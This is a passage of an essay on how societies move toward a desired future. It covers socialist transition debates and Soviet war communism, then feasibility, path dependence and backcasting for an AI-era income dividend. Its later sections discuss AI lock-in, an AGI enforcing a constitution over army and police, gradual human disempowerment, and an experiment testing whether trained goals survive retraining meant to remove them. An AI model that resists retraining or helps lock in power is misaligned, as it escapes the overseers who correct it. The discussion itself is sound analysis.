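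That is useful detail about how to share out goods, and it shows that Marx expected the new society to be unfair for a while. But he doesn't explain how anyone would calculate the labour in a loaf of bread, or what happens if people want more boots than the factories have made. He doesn't say how long any of the three parts would last, or list the first steps. He also doesn't say what a workers' government should do in a country where most people are peasants, which later mattered a lot.

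### Bernstein and Luxemburg argue about the goal

By the 1890s the German Social Democrats were winning large numbers of votes, while their theory predicted a revolution. Eduard Bernstein, who had been close to Engels, wrote in 1898 that the final goal of socialism was nothing to him and the movement was everything. In *The Preconditions of Socialism* (1899) he argued that capitalism was not heading for collapse, because the number of property owners was growing, small firms were surviving, and crises were not getting worse. He concluded that the party should work for wider voting rights, stronger unions, cooperatives and better factory laws, each of which was worth having in itself.

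Rosa Luxemburg answered Eduard Bernstein in *Social Reform or Revolution?* (1899). She supported reforms too, but as a way to prepare workers to take power. She argued that choosing reforms instead of taking power meant choosing a different goal, a capitalism with some of its abuses removed, rather than a slower road to socialism. She compared trade union work to the labour of Sisyphus, because employers and the market would keep pushing wages back down.

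Bernstein was closer to right about the economy than his opponents. Capitalism in western Europe went through two world wars and a depression without the final collapse they expected, and unions won much more than Luxemburg thought they could. But she had a point about where reform would lead. In 1959 Bernstein's party adopted a programme at Bad Godesberg that accepted private ownership and market competition. A movement that judges each step only by its immediate benefits can end up somewhere its founders didn't intend. Bernstein might well have been content with that outcome, since his idea of socialism resembles what the 2026 survey calls a process vision.

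Neither Bernstein nor Luxemburg said much about how to run an economy right after a revolution. Bernstein didn't expect a revolution, and Luxemburg was mainly concerned with whether the party still wanted one.

### Lenin's overnight takeover

Lenin wrote *The State and Revolution* in August and September 1917, while hiding from Russia's Provisional Government. He takes up Marx's 1875 notes on the phases of communist society, calling the first phase "socialism" and the later one "communism". He says that "we do not and cannot know" by what stages people will reach the later phase, or how fast.

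Lenin was far more confident about the beginning of the transition. He thought that once the capitalists and bureaucrats had gone, armed workers could take over control of production and distribution "immediately, overnight". Everyone would become an employee of a single national "syndicate", the word Dr Leete used for Bellamy's Great Trust. In Lenin's view, capitalism had already trained millions of workers in large organisations such as the railways and the post office, and had simplified the necessary accounting until any literate person who knew the four rules of arithmetic could do it. Engineers would do the same work as before, but under the direction of the armed workers.

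Lenin had the uncertainty the wrong way round. He admitted ignorance about events that might be decades off, while the part he called simple began about two months after he finished writing. He also confused keeping accounts with making decisions. A clerk who can add can record that a factory used ten tonnes of steel to make ploughs, but he can't work out by addition whether the railways needed the steel more.

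Lenin also sketched a slower transition. In September 1917 he wrote *The Impending Catastrophe and How to Combat It*, which called for nationalising the banks, abolishing commercial secrecy and forcing firms into syndicates. In spring 1918 he argued for slowing down the seizure of businesses and paying experts well. The Bolsheviks abandoned this slower approach within months.

### War communism and the retreat of 1921

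From the middle of 1918, as the civil war spread, the government nationalised large industry, banned private trade in grain and sent armed brigades to take food from peasants. Historians call these policies *war communism*. *Great War, Civil War, and Recovery* (Markevich and Harrison, 2011) estimates the country's output in these years, within the Soviet borders of the 1920s and 1930s. The table sets 1913 at 100.

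| Year | National income | Large-scale industry | Agriculture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1917 | 82 | 73 | 80 |
| 1918 | 50 | 31 | 61 |
| 1919 | 43 | 17 | 53 |
| 1920 | 42 | 17 | 50 |
| 1921 | 38 | 16 | 45 |
| 1922 | 44 | 22 | 54 |
| 1923/24 | 66 | 40 | 81 |
| 1925/26 | 96 | 89 | 104 |
| 1927/28 | 110 | 118 | 111 |

In spring 1919 the average worker in Petrograd ate fewer than 1,600 calories a day, less than half as much as four years later. Peasants had no reason to grow more than they needed, since the brigades would take the rest, and they hid what they could. Three terrible harvests in a row ended in the famine of 1921. From 1914 to 1923, about 13 million more people died than would have in peacetime, only one in eight of them on the battlefields of the First World War.

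In March 1921, facing hunger, peasant revolts and a mutiny at the Kronstadt naval base, Lenin's government announced the New Economic Policy (NEP). It replaced grain seizures with a tax, so peasants could sell the rest of their grain, and it allowed private trade and small private businesses again. Recovery began the next year, mainly because people put idle factories and equipment back to work. National income passed its 1913 level in 1926/27, but the population had grown, so income per person was still about 3% below its 1913 level in 1927/28.

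### How much does the missing path explain?

Markevich and Harrison think the policies of war communism disrupted the economy more than the fighting did. Output fell fastest before 1919, the year of the fiercest fighting, and the decline was concentrated in the industries the government was nationalising. By their figures, output of large-scale industry fell by 57% in 1918, while output of small-scale industry, most of it still in private hands, fell by only 6%.

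This is good evidence that policy did serious damage, but it doesn't show how much. According to the same paper, 1918 is the worst-documented year of the period. The main decree nationalising large industry came only at the end of June. By then German troops had occupied Ukraine, which had much of the country's coal, and a large factory without coal would have stopped under any owner. About a fifth of the fall in national income between 1917 and 1918 came from soldiers of the old army going home, because the estimates count their services as output.

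The Bolsheviks also inherited a food system that was already breaking down. Across the continent, governments had switched industry to war production, leaving factories with little to sell to peasants, who therefore sold less food. However, by 1917 Russia's output had fallen by only 18%, compared with an average of 23% for the continental powers in the study. The later collapse was unusual. Markevich and Harrison compare it with the Confederacy in the American Civil War, where production halved, but point out that the Bolsheviks, unlike the Confederacy, won their war.

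Historians have long disagreed about whether the government planned war communism or improvised it. Maurice Dobb, a Marxist economist, called it in 1948 an improvisation forced on the government by scarcity and civil war, and E. H. Carr also gave great weight to the emergency. This view has some support, since the tsar's ministers had already imposed grain quotas in 1916 and the Provisional Government had declared a state monopoly on grain in March 1917.

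On the other side, Paul Craig Roberts argued in 1970 that the Bolsheviks were trying to carry out Marx's programme and abolish the market, and Richard Pipes later took a similar view. Their best evidence is a decree from late November 1920, after the last large White army had fled Crimea. It nationalised even small workshops with more than ten workers, or more than five if they had an engine, and had no obvious military purpose. Alec Nove took a middle position, describing a siege economy run by people with a communist ideology.

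Lenin explained war communism in two ways in 1921. In April he said that war and ruin had forced the policy on the party. In October he said that the Bolsheviks had presumed, without considering it properly, that the state could order production and distribution along communist lines in a country of small peasants. Both explanations were convenient, because the first excused the party and the second helped persuade members who hated the New Economic Policy to accept it. But the second is probably the better evidence, because it is the more damaging admission.

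If Roberts is right, the Bolsheviks had a rough idea of the transition. They believed that accounting could replace the market, and they acted on that belief. Nobody had examined it closely beforehand because nobody had worked out the steps in detail. Anyone who had tried to plan 1919 month by month would have had to ask what peasants would get for their grain.

Germany offers a rough comparison. When the Social Democrats came to power there in November 1918, they also had no detailed plan for reaching a socialist economy. They appointed a commission, chaired by the Marxist theorist Karl Kautsky, to work out which industries to take over. The commission recommended public ownership of the coal mines, but the government largely ignored it, and the commission's members resigned the following spring. Germany had also lost a war and was short of food, but it neither suffered a comparable economic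 collapse nor became a socialist economy. The lack of a transition plan can therefore result in very little change or in great harm, depending on how cautious the party in power is.

In notes she wrote in prison in 1918, while the experiment was still going on, Luxemburg accepted that no socialist party had ready-made instructions for a socialist economy. She didn't see this as a weakness, but thought people would have to learn from mistakes, which required elections, a free press and open argument. The Bolsheviks had dissolved the elected Constituent Assembly in January and were shutting down opposition newspapers. The government eventually corrected its economic policy, but only after strikes, revolts and the start of a famine. On this view, the missing path was dangerous mainly because the government had also silenced the people who could have reported that the policy was failing. Karl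 Popper later made a more general case against planning whole societies, partly because planners who do so find it hard to learn from their errors.

Even a workable plan for the transition would not have helped the Soviet Union much if its leader was free to discard it. The economist Robert Allen argues that the country could have industrialised successfully under the NEP, without forcing peasants onto collective farms. Markevich and Harrison disagree. State factories could spend beyond their means, which led to shortages of the goods peasants wanted to buy, and from 1925 agriculture and small industry stagnated. The government then had to raise prices or use force. Stalin chose force, and the famine of the early 1930s killed between 5.5 and 6.5 million people.

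### Wright's three routes

The American sociologist Erik Olin Wright tried to put the transition back into socialist theory. Ulex Project's *Elements of a Theory of Transformation* (2021) summarises the four things he thought such a theory must explain: how the present system keeps itself going, what gaps it has, how society is changing without anyone intending it, and what people should do. Marx wrote a great deal about the first three, but Lenin had to improvise much of the fourth.

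In *Envisioning Real Utopias* (2010), Wright sorts the possible routes to socialism into three types. In *Erik Olin Wright on the transition to socialism* (2009), Wetzel notes that Wright wanted people to judge these routes on evidence, as they would judge a claim about how society works now.

*Rupture* means a direct confrontation in which a movement takes over the state and quickly replaces the main institutions. This was Lenin's route. Wright's draft chapter *Ruptural Transformation* (2009) says that few critics of capitalism still think rupture could work in rich countries, whatever they think of the result. Even a popular government would have to win elections while living standards fell, a period the political scientist Adam Przeworski called the valley of transition.

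*Interstitial* change means building alternatives in the gaps of the present system, such as worker cooperatives or Wikipedia. The P2P Foundation quotes Wright's description of people who work outside the state and avoid confronting it where they can. Owen's cooperative shops are another example. Such projects can start immediately and without anyone's permission, but they can also prosper for decades without changing the firms around them, as New Lanark did.

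*Symbiotic* change, which is closest to Bernstein, uses the state to make reforms that help ordinary people and also solve a problem for employers or officials. Wright's lecture slides, *Logics of Emancipatory Transformation*, compare Sweden with the United States by plotting how well capitalists do against how strongly workers are organised. In his theory, employers lose as unions grow from weak to moderately strong, but can gain again when unions become strong enough to bargain for the whole economy and keep wage demands in check. A country with weak unions would therefore have to pass through the stage that employers like least and would fight hardest, even if many of them could live comfortably with the Swedish result.

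Wright thought no single route would be enough. He expected a mixture, mostly of the second and third, and he offered a compass instead of a map, with principles for telling whether a step goes in the right direction. That is sensible when nobody knows how long the transition will take, and it avoids Lenin's confidence about the first night. It also makes the theory hard to test, because the principles can't show whether an obstacle further along would block the way.

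Global Dialogue, the magazine of the International Sociological Association, also says that Wright was reticent about who would carry out the change. Engels had made much the same complaint about Owen, though Engels believed he knew who would do it. Jacobin's *An Anticapitalism That Can Win* (2016) praises Wright for addressing strategy at all, when the left's thinking about it is "woefully underdeveloped". It suggests that one reason is the great distance between the injustices of global capitalism and any group that could plausibly end them.

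## Choosing a target that can still be reached

Wright's compass only helps someone who has chosen a direction. If a writer's target is Marta's town in 2045, the Senate's votes on the dividend are central. But if the target is a world in 2035 where no government or company can seize control of everyone else, the inspectors in the data centres matter more.

A target should be desirable, but people also have to be able to reach it, and it has to last once they do.

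### Getting there and staying there

Guillery's *The concept of feasibility and its role in moral and political philosophy* credits G. A. Cohen with the distinction between whether a society can be reached and whether it would last. Cohen called these conditions *accessibility* and *stability*. Neither guarantees the other. Anyone can set a top spinning on its point, but it soon falls over. A society without a state might hold together for centuries if it already existed, but people who live under states may have no way to start one.

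A stable society can still change, since Guillery only requires that small departures from it get corrected later. Marta's dividend would be stable if Congress cut it in a bad year and angry voters soon had it restored, and unstable if each cut left the recipients poorer, less organised and less able to prevent the next one.

Accessibility depends on who is trying. According to Pablo Gilabert's *Justice and Feasibility* (2017), people have the power to bring something about if they are able to try and would succeed if they tried. They can fail by never deciding to act, by giving up halfway, or by carrying out their plan and finding that it doesn't work. A president might be unable to face the political consequences of letting Chinese inspectors into American data centres. Another might agree and then back out before the Senate votes. A third might let the inspectors in, only for them to find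 that they can't tell what the chips are computing.

*Political Feasibility* (Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, 2012) proposes two tests of feasibility. The categorical test rules out anything people could not bring about, such as a plan that breaks the laws of physics. The comparative test ranks the remaining options by how likely people are to succeed. Politics, culture and economics mostly affect the ranking, because they make success less likely without making it impossible. "No government would agree to that" is therefore usually a comparative objection, even though it sounds categorical.

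Gilabert's example is a group of workers deciding whether to strike for a 10% raise or a 20% raise. Suppose, using invented odds, that they have a 90% chance of getting 10% and a 20% chance of getting 20%. The smaller demand would then bring an average raise of 9%, and the larger one 4%. The workers should still keep the larger demand in mind, because it has the better outcome and they may want to pursue it if the odds improve next year.

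Gilabert also describes Celeste, a gifted party leader. At her best she would achieve more than her likely successor, Delia, who shares her ideals. But Celeste has held power for a long time and has good reason to fear becoming corrupt. She is free to resist corruption, so "I would probably fail" sounds like an excuse, yet it would be reckless to ignore what she knows about herself. Gilabert suggests that she could step down and also work to change the rules that make leaders easy to corrupt. A government that plans to hold a commanding lead in AI only until it is safe to share is in a similar position. Its leaders could hand the power back, but a writer should ask how likely they are to do so after holding it for ten years.

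People can also make a target more accessible by preparing for it. *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility* (Silva, 2019) gives the example of someone who knows no Portuguese. She can't speak it fluently today, but she could in a few years if she studied. The paper defends Gilabert and Lawford-Smith's account of feasibility against David Wiens, who objects that money, technology and political effort are limited, so goals that are achievable separately may not be achievable together. Silva replies that it would be bizarre to say you can't bake a chocolate cake on Sunday because you can't also cook all your other favourite dishes. That reply is fair when people are judging one policy, but a vision of 2045 includes many policies, and the same taxes may have to pay for several of them.

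### When the best next step leads the wrong way

Suppose life in 2028, with mass layoffs under way, scores 40 out of 100. Congress can raise the score to 55 by paying insurers to keep staff they no longer need, or to 45 by starting a very small dividend. A full dividend would score 80. But a Congress that always takes the best next step will choose the subsidy and stop at 55, because the insurers that receive it will lobby to keep it and their employees will vote for it.

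MacAskill mentions the same problem in a footnote to his Forethought essay on what to aim for, where he compares step-by-step reform to a *hill-climbing* algorithm. Such an algorithm only goes up, so it can get stuck on a small hill when reaching the highest one means going down first.

The philosopher A. John Simmons's *Ideal and Nonideal Theory* (2010) examines John Rawls's distinction between a theory of a fully just society and a theory of what to do in an unjust one. Rawls wanted the steps towards justice to be morally permissible, politically possible and likely to work. Simmons stresses that "work" means helping to reach full justice eventually, so people can't judge a reform only by the injustice it removes now. He would prefer the small dividend if it led to the full one.

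Gerald Gaus was much more doubtful. In *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016) he argued that people know far more about societies similar to their own than about very different ones. The 55 in the example is a fairly safe estimate, since governments have subsidised wages before, but the 80 is partly a guess. So people sometimes have to choose between an improvement they can be fairly sure of and an ideal they may have misjudged. The tyranny in Gaus's title is the risk that people who always choose the ideal will keep giving up real improvements for a future that never arrives.

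With the numbers above, the small dividend is the better bet if it has more than about a 29% chance of leading to the full one and otherwise leaves Congress at 45. (At 29%, the average is 0.29 × 80 + 0.71 × 45 ≈ 55.) Gaus argues that nobody should trust the 80 or the 29% very much. He also noted that an ideal is useful only on some landscapes. People can find the top of a single smooth hill just by climbing, and if the ground is completely jagged, knowing where the top is won't help them judge the places on the way.

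### An urn in which early draws matter most

*Path dependence* means that early events change which outcomes are likely or possible later. The mathematician George Pólya studied a simple example in which an urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another ball of the same colour, and keeps repeating this.

The chance that the first two draws are both red is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The chance that both are blue is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. After ten draws, every number of reds from zero to ten is equally likely. The share of red balls eventually settles, and it is equally likely to settle anywhere from 0 to 1.

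If 8 of the first 10 draws are red, the urn holds 9 red balls and 3 blue ones. Red's current share and its expected long-run share are both 75%. The standard deviation of the long-run share is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 13) ≈ 12 percentage points, down from 29 before the first draw. There is still about a 3% chance that blue ends up with the majority.

Each draw matters less than the one before:

| Balls in the urn | Share of red | After another red | After a blue |
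|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 33% |
| 12 | 75% | 77% | 69% |
| 1,200 | 75% | 75.02% | 74.94% |

Adding one blue ball before the first draw raises blue's expected share by 17 percentage points. Once the urn holds 1,200 balls, three quarters of them red, the same gain takes about 340 blue balls.

### Does the AI transition work like the urn?

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that events in the next few decades could have effects that last about as long as civilisation does. He is responding to the view that nothing we do now, except causing or preventing extinction, will predictably affect the very distant future. The best evidence for that view is that history has been in constant flux. MacAskill replies that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably before it settles in a slot, so past flux doesn't rule out a lasting outcome.

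He takes his definition of lock-in from *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Under it, a feature of the future becomes locked in at a particular time if people could be quite uncertain before then about how it would turn out in the long run, and much less uncertain afterwards. This is looser than the usual meaning, because society can go on changing. Eight reds in ten draws might count as lock-in, even though the drawing continues.

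MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover. The first draw from the urn happens to reduce variance by exactly a third, from 1/12 to 1/18. Although he thinks this century is extraordinarily important, his estimate implies that about two-thirds of the variance will remain in 2100.

MacAskill's clearest mechanism is a constitution enforced by AGI. A dominant government trains an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to uphold it, and gives it control over the army and police. The government keeps copies of the AGI in several places so that no accident can destroy them all. When it trains newer systems, it reloads the original to check that their goals still match the original's. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they meant. Past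 rulers had no such help. They died, their heirs disagreed with them, and their officials drifted from their instructions. Two countries could also enforce a treaty this way if each could verify what the other's AI systems would do.

Rulers would not need any of this technology at the start. MacAskill suggests that a world government could secure its power for 10 years, use that time to secure the next 20, and use those 20 to secure the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

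Whether a regime can stay in power indefinitely depends on how fast its risk of losing power falls. If it has a 10% chance of falling in every period, however long the period is, it has about a one in three chance of surviving ten periods, or roughly 10,000 years, and is certain to fall eventually. If the risk instead halves each period, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the regime has about an 81% chance of lasting for ever.

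MacAskill lists purges and persecutions, including Mary I's burning of Protestants in England, as evidence that people would try to make their views permanent. These examples do show that powerful people often want this. But Elizabeth I reversed Mary's policy within a few years, so his argument relies on new technology making views last when persecution did not.

Lock-in might also happen without anyone planning it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to Marta. Once it stops listening, she will have a harder time getting it to tax anyone else. Each loss of influence makes the next one more likely, as each red ball does in the urn.

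### The case for similar endings

The economist Robin Hanson agreed with most of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, but in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022) he disputed its main concern, that the values controlling people's actions might stop changing. There are several reasons to expect different paths to lead to similar places.

Competition is probably the strongest force pushing different paths toward the same outcome. If one way of running an economy or an army works much better than the others, rivals have to copy it or lose. Technology might have a similar effect, since most inventions eventually become available to everyone, whoever has them first. And if people had enough time and good information, they might come to agree about what makes a life or a society good.

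Only the argument from reflection gives much reason for optimism. Competition could just as easily lead to a bad result everywhere. Kulveit and colleagues partly rely on this possibility, because they think countries and companies that keep people in charge of everything will fall behind. If so, many paths lead to the same loss of control, and the important question is whether people can coordinate to avoid it.

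An urn can also illustrate convergence. Suppose we put each ball we draw back with another of the *opposite* colour. Drawing several reds in a row then makes blue more likely, and the share of red always approaches one half.

A single history gives little evidence about its causes. A biased coin whose chance of landing red is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1 produces each sequence of reds and blues with exactly the same probability as Pólya's urn. Somebody who sees 8 reds in 10 can't tell whether the early reds caused the later ones or a hidden bias caused them all. To find out, they would have to start again with a new urn, or add a ball themselves and watch what happens.

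A few historical cases roughly resemble rerunning history from similar starting points. People in the Middle East, China and Mexico took up farming independently, and their descendants built cities with rulers, taxes and writing, which supports convergence. Korea, which the United States and the Soviet Union divided in 1945, supports path dependence. It had one language and a long shared history, yet the two halves are still extremely different. But eighty years is very short compared with the periods that interest MacAskill.

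Accidents are also useful, because they resemble adding a ball by hand. Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken (2005) compared economic growth before and after national leaders died in office from illness or accidents. Growth changed noticeably when autocrats died, but the deaths of democratic leaders had no clear effect. So it can matter who holds power, especially where nobody else can restrain them.

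For AI, researchers could check whether the leading company's advantage grows or shrinks with each generation of models. They could train a system to protect a set of goals and see whether those goals survive many rounds of retraining by people trying to remove them. They could also give the same AI advisers to groups of people who disagree and see whether the groups move closer together. Growing leads, durable goals and lasting disagreement would support MacAskill. The opposite results would support convergence over the next few decades, the period a writer most needs to know about, but would provide little evidence about the next million years.

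### Blueprint, repair or waypoint

The urn gives one reason to be careful with a *blueprint*, a detailed design for the final society. If early choices have lasting effects, people who follow a bad blueprint may be unable to correct it later. MacAskill thinks this is likely, because every generation has produced confident designs for a perfect society that its descendants found appalling. The Bolsheviks' belief that accounting could replace the market is a smaller example. Still, with a blueprint, people know what to do next and critics have something definite to attack.

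Karl Popper recommended *piecemeal engineering* instead, in which reformers look for the most urgent evils, try a limited remedy, and change it if it does harm. The futurist Kevin Kelly has a similar idea called *protopia*, a society that gets slightly better each year without aiming at perfection.

MacAskill accepts much of this but doubts that it is enough for the transition to superintelligence. He argues that many huge problems will arrive together, and that people will have to decide, for instance, whether to speed AI up to cure diseases sooner or slow it down to become wiser and safer first. This objection is a little unfair to Popper, who told reformers to start with the worst evils. A bigger difficulty is that Popper's method depends on being able to undo mistakes, which rules out irreversible steps such as publishing a model's weights.

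A *waypoint* is an intermediate state chosen because it keeps good end states within reach, whichever proves best. MacAskill calls his version *viatopia*. He compares it to educating a teenager who has no idea what she wants to do, and to lost hikers climbing to higher ground to look around.

The three kinds of target could give Congress different advice about the insurers:

| Target | What Congress might do | How it could go wrong |
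|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | Start the small dividend, because the full one is in the plan | The plan is bad and nobody can change it |
| Step-by-step repair | Pay insurers to keep staff, and review the results | The subsidy blocks something better |
| Waypoint | Choose whichever policy a later Congress could most easily replace | Congress never agrees on where to go next |

MacAskill formally defines a viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. A best feasible outcome is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today. The definition uses the probabilities that a highly intelligent and well-informed observer would assign.

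To see how this works, give a best feasible outcome a value of 100 and an empty universe a value of 0:

- A society with a 60% chance of 100 and a 40% chance of 0 has an expected value of 60, so it is a viatopia.
- A society that is certain to get 45 is not a viatopia.
- A society with a 70% chance of 100 and a 30% chance of −80, which might be a future full of torture, has an expected value of 46. It isn't a viatopia either.

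The first society is surprising because few people would call a place with a 40% chance of ending in nothing a safe place to stop and think. MacAskill includes very low catastrophic risk in his provisional list of what a viatopia might need, but the definition doesn't require it. For people who don't think value can be measured on such a scale, he offers an alternative definition, which is a state with a very high chance of a near-best outcome and a very low chance of an astronomically bad one. The first society probably wouldn't meet that definition.

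The definition can also give too little weight to the intervening years. MacAskill counts a society's whole history as part of its outcome, including the transition. But if civilisation lasts for millions of years, the five years Marta spends without an income hardly change the total. A writer who cares about those years has to add a separate condition about them.

The best-known proposal for a viatopia is the *long reflection*, which MacAskill and Toby Ord have promoted. Humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe, then take its time to work out what the best society would be. MacAskill now thinks the reflection might not take very long, because AI could do much of the thinking.

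### Can a waypoint avoid permanent decisions?

*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* describes what it calls the central paradox of the long reflection. To make catastrophe very unlikely, people would probably have to take large, irreversible decisions about world government, space settlement, changes to the human mind and the use of AI, which are the decisions they were supposed to reflect on first. The survey also raises the question of who would decide when the reflection is over.

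One reply is that a waypoint doesn't have to keep every option open. MacAskill's formal definition doesn't mention options. Permanently preventing anyone from releasing an engineered plague would be lock-in, but would rule out almost nothing that people might want after thinking about it. This reply works well for dangers that nearly everyone recognises, but much less well for deciding who enforces the ban.

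People could also make the necessary decisions temporary. In the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, twelve countries left existing territorial claims unsettled and agreed not to make new ones. The arrangement has lasted more than sixty years. It helped that few people wanted to live in Antarctica, whereas control of superintelligence would be worth a great deal to everyone.

Temporary measures can also become permanent. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970 for an initial 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. That was probably a good decision, but an emergency world government might extend its own term indefinitely for worse reasons. MacAskill's escape velocity begins with this kind of short period of secure power. An expiry date only helps if somebody outside the government is still strong enough to enforce it.

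Waiting has risks too. The survey notes that delay makes sense only if people expect to learn enough to justify it, and that what they learn may not justify it if they are quickly losing influence over AI. Refusing to choose a world government or a rule for space settlement could leave the choice to whoever moves first, and their choice might be just as permanent.

These replies make the paradox less severe but don't remove it. Some early decisions will be hard to reverse whatever people aim at, so anyone proposing a waypoint should list those decisions and give a reason for making each one early. The waypoint also needs someone who could bring it about. A commenter on MacAskill's essay complained about its "ambiguous use of 'we'". This is a serious gap by Gilabert's standard, because a target is accessible only if particular people have the power to reach it.

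A writer can make a waypoint more definite by giving it a date and conditions that someone could check. Marta's waypoint might be that, by the end of 2035, inspectors can tell what every large data centre is computing, the dividend has a source of money that no pending lawsuit could remove, and all emergency powers lapse unless elected legislators renew them. In her current story, the AI companies are still fighting the levy in court at the end of 2035, so to meet the second condition Congress would have to pass a stronger law or start earlier.

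## Working backward from the target: backcasting and three horizons

Marta's waypoint is dated the end of 2035, so a writer can ask what would have to be in place a year earlier, then a year before that, and so on back to something a person could do now. Planners call this *backcasting*. In another workshop method, *three horizons*, a group describes the system it lives in and the one it wants, then argues about the innovations in between.

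### How backcasting began

After the oil shocks of the 1970s, many planners forecast energy demand by extending past growth, which usually led them to recommend more power stations. The American physicist Amory Lovins proposed a "soft path" of efficiency and renewable energy instead. According to Wilson, Tansey and Leroy, soft-path studies started with experts' description of a desirable future and analysed how feasible it was. The Canadian researcher John Robinson named this approach in *Energy backcasting* (1982). In backcasting, a government sets its goals first, then works out how it could meet them.

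Robinson (1990), in *Futures under glass*, proposed using backcasting for changes 20 to 100 years ahead. The full procedure has six steps:

1. Decide what the analysis is for, how far ahead it looks and what it covers.
2. Set the goals and limits that the future has to meet, in numbers where possible.
3. Describe the present system.
4. List the outside factors that planners can't control, such as population growth.
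5. Build a scenario that connects the present to the goals.
6. Work out the scenario's social, economic and environmental effects, and compare them with the goals.

After the last step, planners may have to return to the second. If reaching the target would take more money or land than the country has, they change the target and try again.

Mander (2008), reviewing British energy scenarios, contrasts backcasting with *prospective* scenarios, which extend a few key drivers into the future. The Swedish researcher Karl Dreborg argued in 1996 that backcasting is most useful when a problem is complex, the time horizon is long, and present trends are part of the problem. Mass job loss from AI would fit this description fairly well.

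The early studies relied on experts. In 2006 Jaco Quist and Philip Vergragt described a participatory form of backcasting with five stages. People with a stake in the problem agree on what it is, describe a future they want, work backward from it, draw up an agenda, and get organisations to carry it out. The fifth stage is the easiest to drop because it comes after the workshop has ended and the participants have left.

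### Working backward from 2035

In Marta's story, the lawsuits over the levy run into 2036, so the waypoint's condition about secure funding isn't met. If the lawsuits take three years, they have to start by the end of 2032. Under American law, a company generally can't sue to block a tax before the government collects it, so the Treasury has to start collecting the levy in 2032, and Congress has to pass it in 2031. But the Senate votes the dividend down in 2031. To change that vote, supporters need to win Senate seats in November 2030, with a bill they can defend when asked what counts as computing power.

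| Date | Step | Who takes it | Who resists |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2035 | The last lawsuit against the levy ends | Federal judges | AI companies, which gain from delay |
| 2032 | The first payments arrive and the lawsuits start | The Treasury | AI companies |
| 2031 | The dividend and the levy become law | Congress and the president | Senators who expect a better bill later |
| November 2030 | Supporters gain Senate seats | Voters and campaigners | Donors from the AI industry |
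| 2029 | Officials publish a way to measure taxable computing power | The Treasury | Companies that call the figures trade secrets |
| 2027 | Staff ask the Treasury how such a levy could work | The House Ways and Means Committee | Hardly anyone yet |

In the table, the bank failure and the election that changed the Senate's mind both come after the 2031 vote, so an author who moves the successful vote that early loses the events that explained it. Marta's neighbours are already selling their homes by 2030, and that might be enough to change the vote, but the author has to argue for it.

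In another path back from 2035, Congress still passes the dividend in 2033 but adds a corporate income tax increase that takes effect automatically if a court strikes down the levy. Courts have accepted taxes on corporate income for over a century, so the dividend's funding would be secure however long the lawsuits lasted. This path requires no change to the 2030 election. Passing the dividend in 2031 was therefore necessary only if the levy was its sole source of money. Backcasting is good at finding workable steps, but people easily mistake them for necessary ones.

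### What the three curves stand for

Three horizons came out of work that Bill Sharpe and Anthony Hodgson did for the British government's Foresight programme in the mid-2000s. Andrew Curry and Hodgson described it in a 2008 article. (McKinsey consultants had already used the same name for a way of managing a company's current and future businesses, which is a different method.)

A group draws a graph with time along the bottom. The height of each curve shows how much of society works in a particular way at a given time. People usually sketch the curves by hand, and nobody calculates them.

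- The first horizon starts high and falls. It stands for the present system, which most people depend on but which suits conditions less and less well.
- The third horizon starts near zero and rises. It stands for the system the group wants, and small pockets of it may already exist.
- The second horizon rises in the middle and then falls. It stands for the innovations that people try as the present system falters.

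Practitioners label second-horizon innovations H2+ if they help the third horizon grow and H2− if they prolong the first by patching it up. The same policy can be either, depending on who takes control of it.

A group usually fills in the middle curve late. In the version that Sharpe, Hodgson and others published in 2016, people begin with what is failing in the present and then describe the future they want. Next they look for places where some of that future already exists. After that, they list the innovations under way and argue about who would gain from each one and whether it would replace or preserve the present system. They finish by deciding what is worth keeping from the first horizon.

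Sharpe also links each horizon to an attitude. A manager wants to keep things running, a visionary wants something better, and an entrepreneur wants to try whatever might work now. He thinks a group needs to hear all of them. This is sensible because the manager is often the only one who knows how routine work, such as sending payments, gets done.

### The dividend on three horizons

For Marta's dividend, the first horizon would be a system in which people live on wages, with unemployment benefits for a few months if they lose their jobs. The third would be one in which everyone has an income whether or not they work. A small pocket of it exists in Alaska, which has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982. The group might then put these innovations in the middle:

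| Innovation | How it could lead to the dividend | How it could get in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidies for insurers that keep staff they no longer need | They end on a fixed date, when the dividend starts | Insurers and their employees lobby to keep them |
| Wage insurance for people who take lower-paid jobs | Congress extends it to people who find no job | It convinces voters that they have dealt with the problem |
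| A state dividend, paid from a tax on data centres | Other states copy it and agree on a rate | Data centres move away and the payments shrink |

The group would probably keep the state unemployment offices from the first horizon, because those offices already have the records and bank details of people who have lost their jobs.

Three horizons leaves out the election of November 2030, so a writer who used only that method might not notice that Congress was running out of time. Backcasting includes the election but leaves out the subsidies, because they are not a step toward 2035. Three horizons puts the subsidies in the middle of the page and makes it clear that thousands of people would defend them, which might surprise a writer who used only backcasting. It makes sense to use three horizons first, to find out what is already going on, and then backcasting, to put the steps in order.

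### A day in Washington

*Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a backcasting workshop on AI that the research organisation RAND held with the Long Run Institute on 12 June 2024. The 12 participants included business leaders, financiers, technologists, executive branch staff, and two former members of Congress, one from each party. Most already had some connection to RAND or the institute.

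The organisers didn't have time to let the participants invent their own futures, so they supplied two, both set in 2045.

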